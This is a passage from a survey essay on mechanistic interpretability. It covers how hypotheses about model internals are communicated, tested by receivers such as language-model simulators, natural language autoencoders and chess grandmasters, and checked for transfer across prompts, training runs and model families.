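The sender then tries "the preview version uses a table when the user compares three or more things, unless the user wants a short answer". A new receiver gets 81% right, which reduces the loss to 9 points and preserves 70% of the advantage. The receiver has to be a new person because the first one has already learned something from the task.

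A hypothesis can be passed on with little loss and still be poor. A sender who scores only 62% may pass on everything they know, so a report of the test should include the sender's score.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers automated the receiver's half of this test in 2023. GPT-4 read the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Another language model, the simulator, used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

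Scores were generally low, and lower for later layers. In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easier to explain, the directions they found averaged 0.718. The low scores were therefore partly due to the choice to describe neurons, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no short, accurate description.

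MAIA, an AI agent that investigates the neurons of image models, faced a more demanding test. It can generate and edit images, see how strongly a neuron responds and plan its next experiment accordingly. Its developers compared its explanations with those of MILAN, an older method that works in a single step, and with those of people who had the same tools. The evaluation of each neuron went as follows:

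1. A fresh copy of GPT-4 received one explanation and wrote 14 image descriptions, seven that should activate the neuron strongly and seven unrelated to the explanation.
2. The researchers did this for all three explanations and pooled the 42 descriptions.
3. For each explanation, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven descriptions most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely.
4. The researchers measured the neuron's average activation on each set of seven. A good explanation should produce a high average for the first set and a low one for the second.

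Pooling makes it harder for a narrow explanation to score well. Suppose a neuron responds to all vehicles, but an explanation mentions only buses. Images of buses would activate the neuron, so the explanation would pass a test that used only its own images. In the pooled test, a receiver relying on this explanation might pick images of lorries as unlikely to activate the neuron, and the explanation would lose points because those images do activate it.

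The MAIA evaluation doesn't score the sender, MAIA itself, so a poor result could mean either that MAIA misunderstood the neuron or that it described its findings badly. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking MAIA to sort the same 42 descriptions using the log it keeps of its experiments. In another experiment, on artificial neurons whose function the researchers knew, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people.

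Atkinson and Feucht criticize the OpenAI and MAIA tests because, like the usual test of a feature's label, they do not check the neuron's causal role. The OpenAI team had a stricter score, which measures how much the model's output changes when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. They mostly used the correlation because the stricter score took a lot of compute.

### Text that identifies without describing

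A receiver can also succeed with a false message. The clearest evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Another, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the two together and score them as follows:

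Variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. For three Claude models, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a good deal of the activation can be recovered from the English text.

But this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text stays readable because the researchers first train both parts on ordinary summaries and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The descriptions usually get the theme right but often invent details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might include a king whom the text never mentions.

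Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor only needs enough information to tell one activation from another. A shelf mark similarly identifies a library book without describing its contents.

Experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* support this argument. When autoencoders started out with implausible descriptions, such as one about dogs for a baking recipe, training raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In autoencoders that started with more plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%.

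Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested whether the resulting descriptions of activations helped with auditing. All scores improved early in training. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model had used on a mathematics problem. The researchers suspect that details useful for rebuilding the activation had crowded out details useful to an auditor. A short final phase of training, in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made the descriptions more accurate, but applying this reward for longer made them vague.

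The descriptions carry real information. Qwen3-8B identified a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. This held for almost every phrasing of the question.

Editing a description can test a single claim in it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half of the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The result supports the claim about the rhyme, but not the other claims in the description.

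### Sentence, program, diagram or list

How much of a hypothesis is passed on intact also depends on the form in which the sender states it. The table shows four ways to state the hypothesis about indirect objects in GPT-2.

| Form | What it would contain | What it makes precise | What it leaves out | Length | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | "The model finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other" | Very little | Where this happens, and what happens with unusual sentences | One line | Anyone |
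| Program | Instructions to list the names, count each one and return the name that occurs once | The output for every input | Which parts of the network do the work | A few lines | Programmers |
| Causal diagram | Boxes for the seven classes of heads, with arrows for the signals between them | The order of the steps, and where to intervene | How strong each signal is | One page | Researchers, and others with some help |
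| Circuit listing | The layer and number of all 26 heads, with their connections | Exactly which components to ablate | What any of them is for | Long | Specialists with access to the model |

Writing a hypothesis as a program forces the author to settle questions that a sentence leaves open, such as what happens when no name is repeated. Huang and colleagues, whom Atkinson and Feucht quote, noted in 2023 that many of the best-scoring explanations of neurons were very vague. They considered restricting explanations to a more exact subset of English, but readers would then need training to interpret it, so a programming language might serve better. However, fewer people can read programs than ordinary English. Precision can also mislead, because a program returns an output for every input, including kinds of sentence on which nobody has tested the hypothesis.

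A diagram makes it easy to see what to test. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their diagram had an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "Austin", so changing the middle step should change the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they had drawn the diagram from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, and a reader who didn't know this could easily mistake the diagram for a direct record of Claude's own components.

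No single form suits every receiver. A team that wants to repeat an ablation needs the circuit listing, while a manager would probably learn nothing from it. A sender can include several forms, as long as they all state the same hypothesis. The three-step sentence about GPT-2 and the full list of 26 heads state different hypotheses, because the sentence omits some of what the heads do.

### Keeping the hypothesis apart from its evidence

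Evidence is often harder to follow than the claim it supports. Merry and colleagues keep the two separate but attach both to a particular piece of the model, and they call the whole an annotation.

They compare this with medicine. A patient can understand the hypothesis that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate. A pharmacologist can check the evidence for the same hypothesis, which consists of clinical trials, physiological measurements and studies of how the drug moves through the body.

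The same separation works for a model that predicts heart disease. Suppose one part of it computes

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀

where β₁ is positive. The hypothesis for a clinician is that this part creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. A statistician can verify this from the slope of the curve, 2β₁(age − 50), which is zero at 50 and increases with age. The clinician can use the hypothesis without following the calculation, but cannot work out from it how much higher the risk is at 70. For that, the clinician would need the formula and its numbers.

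They call a claim verifiable if its intended audience accepts the method of checking it, which may be a mathematical proof, an experiment, a logical deduction or a computation. A single hypothesis can therefore carry several kinds of evidence, one for each audience that wants to check it.

The arrangement fails if the sender simplifies the hypothesis until the evidence no longer supports it. For example, "Risk is lowest at 50" sounds like a medical fact, but the derivation only shows what the model computes. Merry and colleagues stress that this kind of evidence is about the model, not the world, and that a fully explained model can still be wrong.

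A receiver with accurate hypotheses about every part of a model may still not know how the parts combine. Suppose one part computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure, and for a certain patient the values are 2 and 3. The receiver still doesn't know whether the model adds them to get 5 or multiplies them to get 6. Merry and colleagues therefore require a separate hypothesis, with its own evidence, for each way the parts combine.

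### New words for machine concepts

All these forms of statement assume that the sender has words for what the model represents. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Their example is move 37 in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, played by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think the general idea behind it is still unknown.

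Familiar words can distort a hypothesis when it is passed on, because readers assume their usual meaning. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one.

One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can express any concept. The researchers accept that this may be true but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can form part of "houseboat" and "courthouse". Another objection is that the gap will close as models improve. The researchers expect systems that outperform people to widen it. Both replies depend on their premise, which they don't try to prove.

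Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and adjusting only its embedding. In one experiment, they trained a word for what Gemma, an open Google model, considers a good answer. Gemma rated several of its own replies to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused. The word works in a prompt, but people still have to infer its meaning from examples.

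Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran a kind of receiver test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma 3, then asked the model for synonyms and descriptions of each word. Gemini condensed the descriptions of each word into a single instruction. They then replaced the word in the prompt with this instruction or with a synonym, and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour remained. In the table below, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

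| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence replies | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, a long description preserved most of the effect and a single synonym preserved little. However, the loss was large for the habit of overusing "like". The 127% for wrong answers is also an imperfect result, because the description told Gemma it could reply with random words or strings of characters, which made the answers worse than the examples the word was meant to capture.

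Some synonyms conveyed the concept only to AI models. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence replies. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash from a median of 37 to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. If AI models were the only receivers in the test, "lack" would look like a fairly good statement of the concept, but no English speaker would guess that it means "brief".

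The vocabulary problem also affects models, which can struggle with new human words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites earlier research in which replacing one word in a text with a recently coined word of similar meaning nearly halved models' translation performance on average.

### Teaching chess concepts by example

Examples can sometimes convey a concept that has no name. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and searched its activations for directions that separated the two. Each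 direction represented a concept. To convey a concept, they used chess puzzles that exemplified it, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on less than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers discarded 97.6% of their candidate concepts at this stage. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

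The human receivers were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles per concept, on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts. Afterwards they solved new puzzles on those concepts. The changes in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
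|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but with this mix of gains and losses, the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.32. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

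The more serious gap is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student network had also studied random AlphaZero positions, but no grandmaster did, so the players' gain may partly reflect familiarity with AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but consider this less likely with world-class players, who look for such moves anyway.

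The scoring may also have hidden some learning, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another.

One player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on one concept. The researchers describe this concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position over the long term, but warn that their description may not capture all of it. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move that later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The experiment did not test whether the player could explain the concept to anyone else.

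## Whether a hypothesis holds beyond the case where it was found

People usually want to use a hypothesis on cases that its author did not test, such as different prompts or a newer model. How far they can rely on it depends on how much has changed and which part of the hypothesis they need. For example, a list of attention heads may be useless for a new model even if that model solves the task in the same way.

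### Five levels of transfer

The table lists five ways a new case can differ from the original, using the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects as the example.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that the hypothesis transfers |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, but not their kind | New names in the same sentence patterns | The same interventions give similar results on held-out prompts |
| The kind of prompt | Three names instead of two | The same heads pass the tests on each new kind |
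| The training run | GPT-2 Small, trained again from other random starting weights | Heads with the same roles pass the tests in several retrained copies |
| The size | GPT-2 Medium | Heads with the same roles pass the tests at several sizes |
| The model family | Llama or Gemma | Heads with the same roles pass the tests in models with other designs and training data |

A hypothesis's success at one level is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. Pope and colleagues' cross-context AUC measures how well a behavioural hypothesis transfers to other kinds of prompt.

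As long as the weights stay the same, researchers can test exactly the same heads on new prompts. In a retrained model they cannot. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two training runs. What can transfer is a role, such as copying the remaining name, or the algorithm that several roles make up. Trott proposes five respects in which components of two models might correspond:

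- function: they do the same job;
- position: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth;
- development: they appear at the same stage of training;
- relations: they interact with other components in the same way;
- configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers matching function the minimum requirement for saying that two models share a circuit. Different networks can perform the same function in different ways, so a match in other respects strengthens the claim.

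### Different prompts in the same model

Researchers who search for circuits on different prompts often find different circuits. Either the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, or the searches found different parts of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

The main task is copying. A prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words as a distraction, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. Prompts differ only in their words. Each prompt takes all its words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common in the training data of the Pythia models, or from a mixture of all four.

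An automatic search called ACDC produced the circuits. It replaces the signal in each connection between a model's components with one from a prompt without the repetition, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. Five models, five sets of words and three repetitions gave 75 circuits.

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion weights, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same set of words and 0.366 for circuits from different sets. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only the lists of connections could conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

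Makou and colleagues tested this idea by starting with a core, the connections that the search had kept for all five sets of words. They added the connections that it had kept for only one set, and measured the gain in accuracy on that set and on the others:

Transfer efficiency = average gain on the other sets ÷ gain on the original set

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the original set and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency for any model was 81%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The supposedly special connections were therefore useful for all kinds of words. Chance seems to largely determine which of them the search keeps. When the researchers repeated the search in the largest model with new words from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared all three times. Yet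 each circuit did about as well on the other repetitions' prompts as on its own.

A test that could never detect a real difference would have given the same result. To rule this out, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In these networks the transfer efficiency was about −6%, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

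Whole circuits transferred less completely than the added connections did. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the search kept more connections for rarer words. Even so, a hypothesis that lists the exact connections found with common words would apply poorly to rarer ones. The tests in most studies would not reveal this, because they keep all outgoing connections of any component in the circuit. Under that more lenient test, the core of the largest model scored 85 percentage points higher.

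Changing the words in a fixed pattern is also a mild variation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant, including pairs from the indirect-object task in all three models tested. The paper presents these pairs as its strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task.

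The two studies are compatible. One varied only how common the words were, while the other compared variants of a task and required each circuit, limited to 5% of the connections, to work alone. A circuit that fails this stricter test may belong to a different algorithm, or it may contain an unlucky choice among redundant connections. Adding its connections to a shared core, as Makou and colleagues did, would help show which explanation is right. They also describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that a name-mover head in the indirect-object task can carry entirely different signals for different sentence patterns while keeping its role. In that case, a description of the algorithm that includes only the head's role holds across sentence patterns, but one that also specifies its signals does not.

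Transfer can also be a matter of degree. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) concerns contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words that have already appeared in its prompt. Circuits found for one type of relation between words worked better on closely related types than on distant ones. Much of what related types shared came from heads that also belonged to a general circuit for all of them. A graph of performance against distance from the original case would be more useful here than a yes-or-no verdict on transfer.

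### Groups of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested groups of neurons on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

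The table below shows median effects. An effect of 1 means the right answer's lead over the intermediate answer has disappeared, and a higher number means the intermediate answer has overtaken the right one.

| Model | Questions on which the answer flipped | Effect on the original question | Effect on other two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1.89 | 0.09 |
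| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

Yavuz measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. Rewording the question barely changed the subsets' order from weakest to strongest, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But the neurons transferred poorly to other questions of the same form, so a hypothesis such as "these neurons handle the first step of two-step questions" would be far too broad.

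Even wide transfer does not always support a hypothesis. In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model chose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. These results are consistent with the hypothesis that the neurons deal with capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other questions about capitals, almost nothing changed, because the neurons had nearly the same activation whatever the question was. The model depended on a constant signal, and nothing suggested that this signal carried information about any particular capital. Anyone who tests transfer by ablation should therefore also try replacing activations with those from other inputs of the same kind.

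### Another training run

If two teams train the same design on the same data, starting from different random weights, they may not get the same attention heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this in 26 designs of small GPT-style models. They trained the smaller designs 50 times each and those with the layout of GPT-2 Small five times. Their stability score for a head works as follows:

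1. Record how the head distributes its attention over the tokens of each of 100 prompts.
2. Compare this pattern with that of every head in the same layer of another copy, and keep the best match.
3. Average the best matches over all the other copies. A score of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same pattern.

In one eight-layer model, the average stability score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The S-inhibition heads of the GPT-2 circuit are in this range, in the eighth and ninth of twelve layers, so a retrained GPT-2 might well lack close copies of them. Longer prompts lowered the scores further.

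The residual stream, the running total to which all the components add their output, was more stable across copies than the heads. Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, but the result would explain how copies with different heads can behave alike. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights small in a more controlled way, made heads in the deeper models more alike across copies with almost no loss in performance. A developer could therefore choose training settings that make explanations more likely to hold after retraining.

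An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it passes on, so these scores do not establish whether two heads have the same function. This limit also applies to an experiment in which Trott tracked previous-token heads, one of the classes in the GPT-2 circuit, through the training of nine copies each of four Pythia models. In every size, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. The hypothesis that a previous-token head forms after about two billion tokens is therefore a better candidate for transfer within this family than the hypothesis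 that it forms in layer 3.

Sparse autoencoders add a second source of randomness, because researchers train them separately from the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only their random starting weights. In one example, autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

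Features that recur when an autoencoder is retrained from different random weights seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that these stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the model's output. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Several of them together, however, can cover the same small region of the activation space in every autoencoder, even though each autoencoder divides the region differently. A hypothesis about the region can then transfer to another autoencoder even when a hypothesis about any single feature cannot. A researcher who labels a feature "refusal" should at least check that a similar feature appears after retraining from other random weights.

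### Other sizes and families

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits recur across models. Early results supported it more for algorithms than for components. Tigges and colleagues (2024, as summarised by Makou and colleagues) followed the indirect-object circuit through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components carrying it out changed.

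*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a smaller model to predict a larger model's circuits. It scores how important each component of the smaller model is for a task, then learns how these correspond to the larger model's components. In tests on two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful to the larger model, and some were more faithful than circuits found by scoring the larger model's components directly. The predictions got worse for harder pairs of models. These results are evidence that the smaller model's circuit contains information about the larger one's, but some of the success may come from the learned correspondence, a problem that also affects the alignment maps of causal abstraction. The results don't establish that the two models run the same algorithm.

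Yavuz's intervention flipped answers in three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but the neurons were selected separately for each model. The smallest subset that changed "Scar" to "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The general claim that a few neurons can shift a two-step answer to its intermediate step therefore transferred across the families, but the number and identity of the neurons did not. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion weights, and Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale estimates.

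### Stating the scope of a claim

Nobody can test whether a hypothesis transfers without knowing what its author meant it to cover. Joshi and colleagues argue that authors should state this in the language of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. They ask for three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question;
- the intervention class, which is the set of changes the experimenter may make to the model;
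- the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

Several hypotheses may fit every tested prompt but disagree on new ones, as with the neuron that might detect either doctors or men. These hypotheses form an equivalence class, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer the published one on new prompts. For example, a researcher might look for a model's representation of sentiment using pairs of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. The method can only find a mixture of the two, which will mislead the researcher when the topic changes and the sentiment doesn't. Someone who had stated the equivalence class could have predicted this failure and would know what data to add.

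Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Common examples were calling a set of components "the circuit" and extending a result from one set of prompts to prompts in general. The researchers call this a pilot study and attribute the pattern more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

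Some researchers reply that a method which works on well-chosen practical tasks needs no such theory. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a practice task justifies wider use only if it rules out explanations that would pass there and fail on the real task. Their logic is convincing, but their remedy is hard to apply. The mathematical guarantees that a method will find a unique answer depend on assumptions about the data, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether these assumptions hold when people use the model is an open question. Testing a hypothesis directly on the new case is still safer where possible.

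The GPT-2 circuit shows what the proposal means in practice. The limits that Joshi and colleagues set out for refusal apply to patching one of its heads, and to the whole circuit. A loose version of the hypothesis is "GPT-2 identifies indirect objects with a circuit of 26 heads". A scoped version would contain the following:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, with the weights that OpenAI released |
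| Prompts | Sentences in the patterns that Wang and colleagues used, with two names, one of which occurs twice |
| Estimand | The average lead of the right name over the wrong one, as a share of the intact model's lead |
| Intervention | Replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names |
| Result | 87% |
| Equivalence class | Any other set of heads that would keep about as much of the lead |
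| Not covered | Other sentence patterns, retrained copies and other models |

The limit on sentence patterns matters because a 2024 study cited by Makou and colleagues found that the circuit failed systematically on certain types of harmless input. The scoped version also omits the three-step algorithm, which is a separate hypothesis and needs evidence about what the heads compute, for example from interchange interventions. The algorithm might also hold in other models, where the list of 26 heads has no meaning.

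### Who has to show that a result carries over

Researchers in other fields have long disagreed about who should show that a result transfers to new settings. In experimental and statistical research, external validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the study that produced it, and the researcher must defend any wider claim. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim treat transfer as a mathematical problem, which they call transportability. They ask which differences between two settings matter, and whether knowing them is enough to calculate an effect in the new setting from results in the old one.

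In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how often each kind of input occurs:

Effect in the new setting = sum over all kinds of (effect for that kind × its share in the new setting)

Suppose that ablating a head lowers the correct name's lead by 2.0 in sentences that begin "Mary and John" and by 1.0 in those that begin "John and Mary", where John is always the giver. If each pattern makes up half of the test sentences, the average effect is 1.5. For a new collection with 10% of the first pattern and 90% of the second, reweighting the effects gives 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.1, with no new experiment. The calculation is valid only if the effect within each pattern stays the same and nothing else relevant has changed. It can't be used for sentences with three names, because the original study included none. It may also fail for a retrained model, because retraining could change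 the effect within each pattern.

Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba replaced external validity with what they called transferability in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), a book about qualitative research, which relies on methods such as interviews and fieldwork. They argued that a researcher who has studied one school cannot know all the others to which readers may want to apply the findings. The researcher's duty is therefore to provide a thick description, one detailed enough for readers to judge whether the setting is sufficiently similar to their own.

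For a hypothesis about an AI model, a thick description would include the model version, the training data if known, examples of the prompts, the exact interventions and the cases that failed. This is useful whatever the researcher claims. But the approach works only if readers can recognise a relevant similarity, and the experiments on training runs cast doubt on whether they can. Two networks with the same design, data and performance look as similar as two settings can be, but their middle layers may still contain different heads. Unlike readers of a study of a school, readers of AI research can rerun the test if they have their own model's weights and the original code.

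Researchers who say that "language models" do something should provide evidence from several training runs, sizes and families. If they restrict the claim to one model, a full description and working code are enough, and anyone who applies the claim to another model should test it there. For example, a company that cites research on an older model as evidence that its new one is safe should test whether the finding holds for the new model.

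### Whether a narrow hypothesis is worse

A narrow hypothesis can be as true and as well tested as a broad one. Whether its narrowness is a defect depends on what people want it for. Trott distinguishes research that aims at general laws from research that describes individual cases, and argues that mechanistic interpretability mostly aims at general laws. An auditor who has to decide whether one deployed model is safe needs only a description of that model, since a mechanism unique to it can do as much harm as a universal one.

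General hypotheses save work, however, because without them researchers would have to start again with every new model. Even if automated tools soon made that easy, Trott argues, researchers would still need to describe how the separately explained models resemble each other. Trott adds that being able to predict which models share a mechanism would itself be a sign of progress.

Breadth should therefore count separately from accuracy. Suppose one hypothesis holds for 95% of prompts in a single sentence pattern and another for 80% of prompts in ten patterns. A single average would hide this difference, whereas a table of results for each level of transfer would let users choose the hypothesis they need. One theorem implies that every explanation simpler than the model fails under some shift of inputs, so failing on some inputs is not enough reason to reject a hypothesis.

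Narrowness counts against a hypothesis when its author narrows it only to escape a failed test. If a circuit fails on sentences with three names and the author then restricts the claim to sentences with two, the narrower claim fits all the known results, but those results no longer test it. The narrower claim needs to be tested on new prompts with two names, preferably with an explanation of why a third name should make a difference. That explanation would also yield a testable prediction about four names.

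## Ranking rival hypotheses on a common scale

Two hypotheses about the same model can contradict each other even when each passes the tests its proponents set. Researchers cannot use scores such as loss recovered to choose between them if each team has used its own baseline. The choice can be hard even when researchers can check every possible input, as a dispute about some very small networks shows.

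### Two explanations of the same networks

The networks learned to combine rearrangements. Swapping the first two of five objects is one rearrangement, reversing the order of all five is another, and doing one after the other gives a third. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which form a mathematical group called S5. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to output their combination, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Each neuron in the network's single hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first rearrangement to a number that depends on the second, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

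Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks multiply matrices. A representation gives every rearrangement a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out two rearrangements in a row. The simplest useful representation gives each rearrangement a single number, 1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network works in three steps:

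1. It converts the two inputs into their matrices.
2. It multiplies the matrices, which gives the matrix of the right answer.
3. For each of the 120 candidate answers, it multiplies this result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest for the right answer.

In the network studied most closely, two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only those two patterns reduced the network's loss on test inputs by 70%.

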